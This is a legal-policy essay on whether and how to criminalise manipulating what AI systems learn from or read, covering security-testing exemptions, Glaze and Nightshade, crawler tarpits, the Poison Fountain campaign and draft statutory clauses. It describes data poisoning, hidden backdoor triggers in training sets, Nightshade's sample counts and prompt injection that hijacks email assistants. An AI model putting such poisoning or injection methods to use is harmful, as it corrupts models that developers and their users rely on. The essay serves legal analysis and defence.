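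For input manipulation, which offence the defence covers matters even more than these limits. The government has discussed a defence to section 1, the access offence, but section 3 more closely fits poisoning and prompts that disrupt a system. An accredited researcher who deliberately made a live model malfunction could meet every condition of the defence and still be guilty under section 3.

Parliament must also decide who bears the burden of proof. Under many English defences, the accused need only raise some evidence, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. Under others, the accused must prove the defence on the balance of probabilities. Having to prove the defence would be hard on a researcher working alone, who may have no contract, supervisor or ethics committee to confirm what they were doing.

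The CyberUp Campaign had proposed a broader defence, based on principles in its *Protecting legitimate cyber security activity* (2021). Courts would weigh harm against benefit and consider proportionality, intent and competence. This defence would cover far more research and adapt better to AI systems, but testers would find it harder to predict the outcome, and an exemption is supposed to remove that uncertainty.

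### Dishonest intent in the UN convention

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Its access offence resembles the Budapest Convention's, and both let countries limit the offence to people with a "dishonest or criminal intent". This option helps researchers only if their own country uses it.

If a country makes dishonesty an element of the offence, the prosecution must prove it, so a researcher who stays silent can still be acquitted. Most exemptions don't give researchers this advantage. But dishonesty is a vague term. A tester who opens an account under a false name because the company banned their first one may look dishonest to a jury, even if they were testing in order to report a flaw.

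The option to require dishonesty also applies only to the access offence. Countries have no such option for interference with data, which is closer to poisoning, though they may require serious harm. A separate article on prevention encourages countries to recognise the contribution of security researchers, but only as far as their own law permits the research.

### Company safe harbours

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the safe harbour built on the Justice Department's policy and on the company's earlier promise for security research. The safe harbour also covers work on AI safety and unintended behaviour, which the department's policy may not cover. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith research on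 its own AI systems as authorised, not to take legal action, and to relax terms of service that would otherwise forbid the work.

Such a statement promises not to sue, and it also affects criminal liability. Hacking offences require a lack of permission, so a company that authorises a test in advance removes an element that the prosecution would have to prove. The statement can also cover account bans, which no criminal exemption does. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers for both a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against suspension, with some independent check on who qualifies or on disputed bans.

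But, as Woolslayer notes, a company's promise does not bind anyone else. If a tester's prompt makes a chatbot retrieve data from a supplier's server, the supplier can still complain. GitHub, the code-hosting company, reduces this risk by asking an affected third party to agree not to take legal action before giving it details of a report. Consent is harder to get for a data set that anyone may use, because its operator can authorise a test contribution but cannot consent for all the developers who might later train on the data.

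### Attackers who pose as researchers

The main objection to exemptions is that criminals will claim them. In the House of Lords debate, Lord Fuller warned of a "hacker's charter", as Parallel Parliament records. A 2016 case at the ride-hailing company Uber shows that the risk is real. Two men stole data on 57 million of its users and drivers and demanded money. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, paid them $100,000 through the company's bug bounty programme and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

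Both men pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Sullivan over the cover-up. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction and rejected his argument that the agreement had retroactively authorised the men's access. None of the exemptions in the table would have protected the two men, because they had copied a huge amount of data and demanded payment.

Industry groups told The Record that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the US all have less restrictive laws than the UK, and that none had reported difficulty in prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. The absence of reports is weak evidence that these laws don't hinder prosecution, because the Belgian statute is only a few years old and it is not clear that anyone has looked for failed prosecutions.

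The objection has more force when police catch someone early. A person arrested an hour after entering a system may claim that they were about to report the flaw, and under a 24-hour rule they would not yet have missed the deadline. Poisoning makes this worse, because months may pass between planting a trigger and using it. An attacker could keep an unsent disclosure letter in case investigators came. Requiring testers to record their plan with an independent body before they start would prevent this, but it would also exclude people who find a flaw by accident.

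### A tester who means to make the model fail

An intent requirement alone does not protect security testers, because they usually intend the result that the law forbids. Someone testing whether a filter stops poisoned samples may have to try to make the model fail. That person would then have the intent required for the US offence of intentional damage and for section 3 in the UK. Their good motive would matter to the sentence or to a prosecutor's decision whether to charge, but it would not be a defence.

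Requiring an intent to deceive, as in *Phillips*, would not reliably protect the tester either. In 2020 two researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system would notice deliberately flawed contributions. They submitted small, plausible patches that would have introduced vulnerabilities, and said that they alerted the reviewers before anyone could merge one. The test would not have worked if the reviewers had known about it, so deception was part of the design.

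Nobody prosecuted the researchers, but in April 2021 a senior Linux maintainer banned the whole university from contributing, and the researchers withdrew their paper. The reviewers had not agreed to be experimented on, and they and their colleagues had to recheck other contributions from the university. The case closely resembles clean-label poisoning because each patch looked like an ordinary improvement. It also shows that people can reasonably object to a test even when the researchers meant no lasting harm.

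Only an offence that required a further harmful aim, such as defrauding someone or causing lasting damage, would clearly exclude such testers. Even then, the protection would come late, because courts decide intent at trial and police may search a home or seize computers long before that, as they did in Japan over links to a looping pop-up.

Researchers can avoid most of this by poisoning only models they have trained themselves, as Souly and colleagues did, because they then need nobody else's permission. But that method cannot show whether a commercial developer would have collected the poisoned documents. To test that without the developer's help, someone would have to put the documents where the developer might collect them, and could not be sure of getting them back.

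## Correction, protest and self-defence by altered data

Like security testers, some other people have a respectable reason to interfere with a model. Some want a chatbot to stop repeating a falsehood about them, and some artists and website owners want AI companies to stop taking their work. Others object to AI itself and set out to damage it. The table applies three possible offences to these groups. The first two depend on the person's purpose, and the third mainly on what the person supplies.

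| Person | Acting to influence a model | Acting to impair a model | Knowingly supplying false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who publishes true pages to correct a chatbot | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Artist using Glaze, which disguises a style | Covered | Arguable | Probably not covered |
| Artist using Nightshade, which teaches a model wrong associations | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
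| Site owner who feeds junk to unwanted crawlers | Covered if the owner wants a model to learn from it | Covered on the same condition | Covered if the junk makes false claims |
| Campaigner who plants faulty code | Covered | Covered | Covered if the code passes for working code |

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of anyone in these groups being prosecuted, sued or formally threatened with legal action for altering data. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) calls the legal position of individuals unclear, but notes that US or UK computer crime laws may apply to them.

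### A false murder story

When a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT about himself, it replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf (noyb, *AI hallucinations*, 2025). The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires personal data to be accurate. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reports that Ireland's regulator is now handling the complaint.

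Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay, and to have incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement of their own. This right has been hard to use against a language model. noyb reports that in a case about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the data and could only block it in response to certain prompts.

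Publishing an accurate page may correct a chatbot faster than filing a complaint. Schneier notes in *Poisoning AI Training Data* that Thomas Germain's hot-dog page changed chatbots' answers in less than 24 hours. An accurate page can reach chatbots the same way. ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after OpenAI had it search the web for information about people, but noyb warns that the false story may still be in the model's data. Anyone trying to correct the model itself would have to wait for the developer to collect the new pages and train on them, and neither is guaranteed.

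An offence of intending to influence a model would cover this corrector. Article 16 might not provide a defence, because it requires the company to correct the data and does not say that people may correct it themselves. But it would make it very hard to argue that an accurate answer impairs the model, since EU law already requires accuracy.

A ban on knowingly supplying false data more directly protects someone who corrects false data. It would also apply to a convicted fraudster who publishes denials of the conviction and calls them corrections, but not to one who buries the conviction under dozens of true but flattering pages, a common technique in commercial generative engine optimisation.

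### Glaze and Nightshade

Computer scientists at the University of Chicago developed both tools after artists asked them for help. Each changes a picture's pixels in ways that people barely notice but that alter what a model learns from it. Glaze disguises an artist's style. Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art* gives the example of a bubbly cartoon that a model might interpret as closer to Picasso's cubism. Glaze is aimed mainly at people who try to imitate an artist by fine-tuning their own copy of a model on 10 to 20 of the artist's pictures.

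Nightshade does more damage. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) describe how a user can alter ordinary pictures of dogs, captioned as dogs, so that a model detects the features of a cat. If a developer trains on enough of these pictures, the model draws a cat when someone asks for a dog.

The attack needs few pictures because even a huge data set contains relatively few of any one thing. Shan and colleagues examined concepts in a widely used set of 600 million captioned images and found that over 92% of them each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000 images. A poisoner only has to outweigh the images of the chosen concept and closely related ones. Crude poisoning with wrong captions took 500 to 1,000 samples, while Nightshade needed fewer than 100 to control what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced for a prompt.

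Poisoning "fantasy art" also damaged pictures of dragons and imitations of the fantasy artist Michael Whelan. When the team poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, the model scored worse overall than a system from 2017. With 500 concepts, it scored little better than a program that produced random noise.

An offence of intending to impair a model clearly covers Nightshade, because its makers say that they seek to corrupt the base model for all users. They do this to make companies respect artists' refusals and pay for licences, but criminal law generally treats the means a person chooses as intended, whatever the further goal. Glaze is easier to defend because it keeps a model from learning one artist's style without reducing what the model could already do. A prosecutor could reply that the user wants the imitator's copy of the model to produce the wrong style.

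Artists could also argue that their purpose is conditional, since a developer who does not use their pictures is not harmed. Under the *Model Penal Code*'s rule on conditional purposes, this argument is reasonable if the offence exists to protect developers who have permission to use their data. It is weaker if the artists uploaded their pictures to a platform whose terms let it license them for training, because the developer may then have permission and still get a damaged model.

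In *How Researchers Are Helping Artists Poison AI Scrapers*, a blog post for the marketing company HubSpot, del Principe applies the intentional-damage offence in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to Nightshade. The offence requires a person to knowingly cause a transmission, and someone who only posts a picture may not do so. Del Principe argues that Nightshade's users can hardly deny expecting developers to collect their pictures, since the tool exists to deter that collection. This is a fair point, but a user can expect a transmission without knowing that one will happen.

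A ban on false data would probably not apply to either kind of artist, because a picture of a dog captioned "dog" is accurately labelled. But for the same reason, it would not apply to the clean-label attacker either.

The practical case for these tools is that artists have few alternatives. *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* (Yacura, 2024) points out that OpenAI's opt-out form removes pictures only from future data sets. But the tools cannot protect work that a developer has already collected, and treating a single picture can take hours. The University of Cambridge describes a program, LightShed, that detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and restored them to their original form. Shan and colleagues had expected Nightshade to be useful even when detected, because a developer would leave the picture out of the training data. With LightShed, a developer could instead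 clean the picture and train on it.

Copyright law might help artists here. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to a protected work. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) suggests that applying Glaze probably counts both as an explicit opt-out and as such a measure, but leaves open whether section 1201 applies. But anyone can open and copy a glazed picture. Glaze limits what a model can learn from the picture, which a court might not regard as controlling access.

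### Junk for unwanted crawlers

AI companies collect web pages with automated programs called crawlers. A site can publish a file called robots.txt listing the pages that crawlers should avoid, but nothing forces a crawler to obey. Bloomberg Government's *Websites Turn to Charging AI Scrapers They’ve Struggled to Block* says the file has no legal weight and quotes one expert as saying that most scraping bots now ignore it.

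Some site owners have responded with traps. The program Nepenthes generates an endless supply of linked pages, which can keep a crawler from ever reaching the real content. A similar program, Iocaine, is designed more to poison the crawler's data. Its maker told Ars Technica, in *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, that AI crawlers had been using nearly all of his server's bandwidth and that the trap immediately removed about 94% of the bot traffic to his site.

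404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze to Trap AI Crawlers In* quotes the website for a program called Nepenthes, which describes a "defensive" use, hiding a site's real pages, and an "offensive" one for people who "just want to see these AI models burn". An offence of intending to impair a model would distinguish a site owner who wants relief from the traffic from one who wants to do damage. But both may run the software with the same settings, so a prosecutor would have to rely on what they wrote or said to prove intent. The website's warning that the code is "deliberately malicious" would also matter under the laws on supplying tools.

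Transmission is easier to prove against a site owner than against an artist, because the owner's server sends the junk directly to the crawler. Whether the owner acted without authorisation is less clear. If the site owner is like the householder in *Lennon*, the crawler is like a caller who ignored a notice to stay away.

A ban on false data would produce odd results. It might not cover even the crudest junk, such as random strings of words, because these are neither true nor false. It would also allow the maze that the internet company Cloudflare built from AI-generated pages, which used real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. But the ban could apply to a publisher who plants one invented fact to detect copying. eDiscovery Today's *Data Poisoning* reports that companies already plant such markers, which can serve as evidence that a developer trained on their material.

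Publishers were planting false data to detect copying long before AI. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company had put four fictitious entries in its directory, and they turned up in a competitor's. The company lost its copyright claim because the law did not protect its basic listings, but the US Supreme Court did not criticise it for the false entries.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, is an open attempt to damage AI systems. Landymore (2026) explains in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project gives website owners links to hide in their pages. Crawlers that follow the links collect code containing logic errors and other bugs. The project's members state on its website that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they consider a threat to humanity. An anonymous source told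 *The Register* that the members work for major US AI companies.

Intent is usually the hardest element to prove, but these campaigners have stated theirs publicly. A prosecutor would still have to identify them and, if the offence required a result, show that the buggy code had made a model worse. Landymore notes that AI companies may be able to filter the code out. A ban on false data would be harder to apply, because a bug is not a false statement. The prosecution would have to argue that the code falsely passes for an ordinary working program.

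Three researchers at Monash University in Australia argue in Stuff's article that poisoning can be justified as civil disobedience when it resists serious injustice. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who considered civil disobedience a stabilising force in a constitutional system even though it is illegal by definition. Their argument supports a lighter sentence or a decision not to prosecute, but it is not a defence to the charge. Rawls also expected people who disobey to act publicly and accept the legal consequences, which is hard to reconcile with hidden links and anonymous members.

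Protesters can pressure AI companies without supplying bad data. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes "data strikes", in which people withhold or delete their data so that a company's systems work less well. Strikers may have the same purpose as Poison Fountain, but some only use their legal right to have their data deleted. An offence that covered any act intended to impair a model would include them too, so even an intent-based offence needs a careful description of the act.

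### Jokes, lies and free speech

In June 2026 members of a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into the AI summary of the search engine DuckDuckGo. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) quotes one of their posts, in which Trump caught the disease from the vice president, who had died aged 205. Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the content "clearly satire". A ban on supplying false data to AI systems would cover the post's author, even though no sensible reader would believe the post.

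Such a ban would face serious constitutional problems in the United States. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours. The justices in the majority gave different reasons, but they agreed that a statement does not lose all constitutional protection just because it is false. Fraud laws survive because they deal with lies that cause harm or benefit the liar. A ban limited to lies told for profit would therefore be much more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than a general one, and it would not cover the rabies joke.

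A law aimed at technical effects might be easier to defend. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. A legislature could try to justify a ban on Nightshade in the same way. The argument would be stronger against Poison Fountain, whose hidden code is hardly meant for human readers.

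Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires restrictions on expression to be set out in law and necessary in a democratic society. A ban on publishing anything that changes a model's output would be hard to justify under that standard, because it would cover much of what people put online.

### Complaints from an uninvited scraper

Artists and site owners can reasonably argue that a company that takes their data without asking should not be able to complain about its quality. They made the company no promise and sold it nothing. In a civil case, a judge might well decide that the company took the data at its own risk.

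The developer may also have broken the law. Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) lists possible claims against scrapers, including copyright infringement, breach of contract and violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But it is often unclear whether a particular act of scraping was unlawful. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free* explains that companies now cite robots.txt in court as evidence that a scraper knew it lacked permission. Early rulings have exposed weaknesses in one version of that argument, that ignoring the file bypasses a technical protection.

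Criminal law also protects wrongdoers, so it is a crime to steal from a thief. The law also limits the traps people may set. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Iowa's Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple whose spring-loaded shotgun had wounded a man breaking into their empty farmhouse, mainly because it held that human safety matters more than property. A site owner whose trap only wastes a crawler's time is in a far better legal position than the couple, unless the trap ends up hurting people.

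### People who rely on the model

OpenAI has commented on Glaze and Nightshade only indirectly. According to 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"*, a spokesperson said the company was always trying to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse". A Microsoft director quoted by Ars Technica called poisoning "a serious threat to machine learning models" but said all the leading companies had developed countermeasures.

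The developers' best argument is that poisoning could harm their users. Stuff warns that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms that protesters want to prevent. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also warns of a huge risk of collateral damage. Someone who posts poisoned material for any crawler to find cannot choose who trains on it, and a company that never ignored anyone's instructions may later use a data set that contains it.

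How serious the harm is depends on what the poison does. A person who asks for a picture of a dog and gets a cat can see the mistake and try another program. A programmer who gets subtly faulty code from a model may not notice, and could install it in a hospital or a bank. That risk counts against Poison Fountain much more than against an illustrator. A campaigner who understood the risk and went ahead could be reckless about the harm without wanting to hurt anyone.

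## Draft clauses for AI inputs, tested on the same five cases

No country or US state appears to have made it a general offence to manipulate what an AI system takes in, and no bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to propose one. Lawmakers have instead imposed duties on the companies that build AI systems, punished people who use AI to commit crimes, and tried to stop foreign competitors from copying American models.

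### What legislatures have written

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act names the conduct most clearly. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples. Regulators can fine a provider that fails to, but the Article does not punish the attacker. Smuha explains that the Act is "product safety legislation at heart", so its duties fall on the product's suppliers. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that such attacks are "fairly easy to mount", which is a good reason to require defences regardless of the criminal law.

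US state laws on advanced AI also regulate developers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* recommends Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack to other legislatures. The law defines it as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs a system or its data, so testing with the system owner's consent is not a cyberattack. But the definition describes a risk that developers must plan for, not a crime. Because it requires access, it also would not cover someone who only posts poisoned pages.

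A 2025 New York bill would create a crime called "unlawful introduction of a computer contaminant" and let victims sue, according to BillTrack50's *NY A07836* (2025). It is a general computer-crime bill, so a court would have to decide whether text that spoils a model is a contaminant.

Other criminal provisions concern people who build AI systems or use them to do harm:

- A Tennessee bill would make it a serious felony to train a model to encourage suicide, among other things, as National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) explains.
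- Under a 2026 act of the Wyoming Legislature (2026), having used an AI system to commit an offence "shall not be a defense to a criminal charge".
- Italy punishes harmful deepfakes with one to five years in prison and has raised the penalties for existing crimes committed with AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Italy’s First-In-Bloc EU AI Law Establishes Prison Sentence for “Harm-Causing” Content*.

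Vietnam's AI law is broader. It prohibits "unlawfully appropriating or exploiting AI systems for illegal purposes," according to Vietnam Law Magazine. Poisoning could count as exploiting a system, but a court would have to look to another law to decide whether the poisoner's purpose was illegal. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) describes China's campaign against AI data poisoning as a four-month effort. The campaign did not create a new offence.

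### A US bill that lists evidence of purpose

The most detailed recent drafting on intent is in the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a bill that members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced in April 2026. It concerns distillation, in which a developer copies a model by training another on its answers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, and The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) records the vote as 43 to 0. The bill would lead to a public list of offenders and to sanctions, not prison.

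As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The person must also have bypassed access controls, used fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms that specifically ban this use. Officials may infer the purpose from all the circumstances, including the volume and pattern of the queries, whether they concentrate on particular capabilities, whether several accounts were used in coordination, and whether the activity matches another model's development timetable.

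The bill would not apply to a poisoner, who is not copying anything. But a similar list could help prove a poisoner's purpose, for example from the number of samples, the coordination between accounts and the timing of test runs. The danger is that someone who tests one safeguard with thousands of similar prompts from several accounts would match every item on the original list except the timetable.

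Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects to its reliance on terms of service, which differ between companies, change often and ban much harmless conduct. Maldonado would define the wrong as intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction and add explicit protection for academic research and security testing.

### Proposals to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

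In *Zero-Day Delivery*, a 2024 article on military logistics, Mohr proposes that Congress extend the Act's definition of damage to "any impairment to the output of a program or system". Mohr is concerned about inputs such as a doctored order for 10,000 gallons of fuel that a supply system reads as an order for 10,000 missiles. Like other adversarial inputs, such an order probably causes no damage under the present definition.

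A new definition of damage would help less against poisoning, because it would not settle whether posting bad data online counts as transmitting it. Mohr shares that doubt and adds that a rule treating it as transmission could create "overwhelming liability". Mohr recommends that the armed forces not train logistics models on public data, but developers of commercial chatbots could hardly follow that advice.

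Mohr also argues that the amendment need not worry civil-liberties groups, partly because it is meant to protect military operations. That is unconvincing, because neither the proposed wording nor, as Mohr acknowledges, the Act is limited to military systems.

Burt and Geer (2019), in *The Budapest Convention Offers an Opportunity for Modernizing Crimes in Cyberspace*, would shift the emphasis from trespass to intentional harm. Their draft would make it a crime to intentionally harm data or software outside a person's "lawful control or possession". Harm would include outcomes achieved "through the use or manipulation of input data" and "designed to undermine, slow or retard the performance of any software system". They offer this wording as a starting point.

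The draft covers poisoning and altered road signs without requiring access or transmission. Burt and Geer accept that police, lawyers and judges would need more technical skill to work out what someone intended, and expect them to acquire it. They also believe the draft would free security researchers from fear of prosecution. That seems too hopeful, because a tester often means to make a system fail. The draft does not mention permission, so even a hired tester would have to argue that the contract gave them lawful control of the client's system.

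Khanna, who concentrates on prompt injection, would extend "exceeds authorized access" to cases where someone compels an authorised system to act "outside the scope of the user's sanctioned objectives". This describes a hijacked email assistant well, but the person who wrote the hidden instruction still accesses nothing, so Congress would also have to make the writer responsible for the assistant's access. Khanna would also make companies that deploy AI agents civilly liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions against prompt injection. As a precedent, he cites the Federal Trade Commission's 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess, which had not protected its customers against SQL injection.

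Any amendment would face a long-running argument over whether the Act is already too broad. In *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), the digital-rights group EFF calls the Act outdated and vague and urges Congress to narrow it. A Justice Department official told a conference in 2022 that Congress had considered changes to help researchers but that concerns about extortion had stalled them, according to The Record. A 2025 Senate bill would instead add a penalty for conspiracy and increase sentences, according to Alger's *Cyber Conspiracy Modernization Act proposed, cyber expert weighs in* (2025).

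Legislatures could also leave the matter to existing law. Tomlinson and colleagues list fraud, nuisance, libel, misappropriation and privacy among the claims available against people who plant false material in training data. Most of these claims suit a person or business that the false material describes, and are of little use against an attacker whose samples are all correctly labelled.

### Four model clauses

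The four clauses below are illustrations, and no legislature has proposed them. "Permission" here means the operator's express consent. An operator does not give that consent merely by collecting public pages.

1. *Bare conduct.* A person commits an offence who, without the operator's permission, adds to or alters data that an AI system uses. The prosecution need not prove any state of mind.
2. *Knowledge.* A person commits an offence who, without the operator's permission, adds to or alters data that an AI system uses, knowing that this is likely to impair the system.
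3. *Purpose.* A person commits an offence who, without the operator's permission, adds to or alters data that an AI system uses, with the purpose of causing death or injury, defrauding anyone, exposing confidential data or impairing the system.
4. *Layers.* (a) A regulator may fine a business that promotes a product with material statements that it should know are false and that an AI system may repeat. It may also fine anyone who puts an undisclosed trigger into a shared data set against the data set's published rules. (b) Anyone who does what clause 3 describes commits an offence. (c) Neither rule applies to a person who acts only to find or fix a flaw, does no more than that requires and promptly reports the result to the operator.

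Clauses 2 to 4 also need a definition of impairment. A wide definition covers any change in the system's output, while a narrow one covers only changes that cause serious loss, such as an injury, a large financial loss or the failure of a service that people depend on. The table applies both definitions to clauses 2 and 3, and the narrow one to clause 4.

| Person | Clause 1 | Clause 2, wide | Clause 2, narrow | Clause 3, wide | Clause 3, narrow | Clause 4, narrow |
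|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter, who plants fake articles | Covered | Covered | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Fine and crime |
| Tester, who probes a live model uninvited | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Disputed | Exempt after a prompt report |
| Illustrator, who alters pictures to spoil training | Covered | Disputed | Not covered | Covered | Disputed | Crime disputed |
| Corrector, who publishes true pages | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
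| Attacker, who hides a trigger in correctly labelled samples | Covered | Disputed | Disputed | Covered | Disputed | Fine, crime disputed |

### Bare conduct

Clause 1 needs the least evidence. A prosecutor must show who supplied the material, that an AI system used it and that the operator had not agreed. Even this could be hard to prove, because only the developer may know which pages the system used.

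The clause covers all five people, nearly everyone who has a website, and every honest contributor to the data set that the attacker poisoned. A drafter could protect those contributors by treating an open invitation to contribute as permission, but the attacker's samples might then be permitted too, because they are correctly labelled. The tester's guilt depends on the company's terms, so the same prompts would become lawful if the company changed its terms to welcome testing. Maldonado makes the same objection to the bill on copying models.

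### Knowledge of likely impairment

Clause 2 requires only that the person knew impairment was likely, which is easier to prove than the practical certainty the *Model Penal Code* requires. Under the wide definition, it still covers the corrector, who publishes pages because a chatbot will probably read them and change its answer.

The illustrator's case is less certain, because someone who posts a dozen altered pictures has little reason to expect any effect on a large model. The illustrator might know that an effect was likely if the pictures were part of an organised campaign, or if an imitator was about to fine-tune a model on them. A prosecutor could look for evidence of that knowledge in messages about the campaign or tests on a small model.

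To convict the attacker, a prosecutor must prove the attacker believed that some developer would probably train on the data set and that there were enough samples to create the backdoor. The prosecutor could use download figures and the attacker's own test runs to prove both beliefs. But an attacker who thought success unlikely and tried anyway would not be liable, even though the corrector would be.

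The narrow definition excludes the corrector, the illustrator and the tester. Whether it covers the promoter depends on the product. Fake praise for a kettle is unlikely to cause serious loss, but a false claim that a wristband detects heart attacks could lead to someone's death. The client's product tests and any complaints would show what the promoter knew. The statute should also state whether many small losses add up to a serious one, since a fake recommendation may cost each of 100,000 shoppers only a few pounds.

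The attacker may fall outside the narrow definition for a different reason. Someone who poisons a public data set may not know whether a hospital or a toy company will train on it, and so may not know that serious loss is likely.

### Purpose to cause a listed harm

Under the wide definition, clause 3 covers all five people, because all of them want to change what a system produces. The other harms on the list then make no difference.

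The narrow definition covers the promoter if the articles make false factual claims to win sales, because fraud is on its list of harmful purposes. It does not cover a promoter who publishes only true but one-sided praise. The corrector has no harmful purpose, so would not be covered even after making an honest mistake.

A tester who tries to make a chatbot insult its user intends none of the listed harms, but one who tries to make it reveal another customer's records does intend to expose confidential data, at least to themselves. The second tester's prompts would prove that intention, and clause 3 makes no exception for good motives.

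Whether the illustrator intends serious loss depends on what they hope to do to the developer. One illustrator may only want a model to fail at copying their work, while another may want to force a company to throw away an expensive training run. The pictures would look the same in both cases, though public posts might reveal the illustrator's aim. A drafter could settle this by excluding losses that developers suffer because they used someone's work without permission.

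Prosecutors must prove what the attacker wanted the planned failure to achieve. If the trigger makes an email assistant forward private messages, the backdoor itself is strong evidence that the attacker's purpose was to expose confidential data. If the trigger produces gibberish, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment, prosecutors would need messages or other evidence that the attacker wanted to cause serious loss. They would not have to prove that the backdoor worked, only that a developer had used the documents.

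Clause 3 could miss an attacker who sells the secret of the trigger to strangers and does not care what they do with it, because that person's purpose is to make money. Adding "or enabling another person to cause" one of the listed harms would close much of the gap.

### Layers

Under clause 4, a regulator could fine the promoter using the articles, proof that they were false and evidence of what the business should have known. Prosecutors could reserve the criminal rule for the worst lies. The attacker would face a fine if the data set had a published rule against hidden triggers, and the regulator would not have to prove what the trigger was for. Without such a rule, only the criminal part would apply, with the same problems of proof as clause 3.

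The exemption protects the tester who was looking for leaked records only if the tester promptly reports the flaw to the company. A tester who announced the flaw on social media and never told the company would lose the exemption. It might also protect a researcher who planted a trigger in a public data set and reported it the next day, even if developers had already downloaded copies that the researcher could not retrieve. Requiring the data set operator's consent in advance would exclude this researcher, but it would also end most surprise tests of the operator's filters.

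The civil rule could still burden some honest people. A shopkeeper who corrects a chatbot's account of a product and carelessly gets a material fact wrong might be fined, though not prosecuted. The clause is also much longer than the others, and small businesses would need to understand it to comply.

### A definition between the two

The wide definition of impairment makes correction an offence, and the narrow one may excuse an attacker who cannot foresee who will be hurt. The statute could instead define impairment as making a system worse at something its operator relies on it to do, which is the test a court might use for damage to a poisoned model. This is close to Burt and Geer's phrase about undermining performance.

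Clause 3 would not cover the corrector, because a true page makes a chatbot more accurate. A working backdoor would count as impairment, so the clause would cover the attacker without proof that they meant anyone to suffer serious loss. But it would also cover the illustrator, who wants models to draw badly, unless the statute did not protect developers who had used the pictures without permission. It would cover some testers too, so it would need the exemption in clause 4. Prosecutors would also have to prove what the operator relied on the model to do, which is simple for a spam filter but much harder for a chatbot that people use for almost anything.
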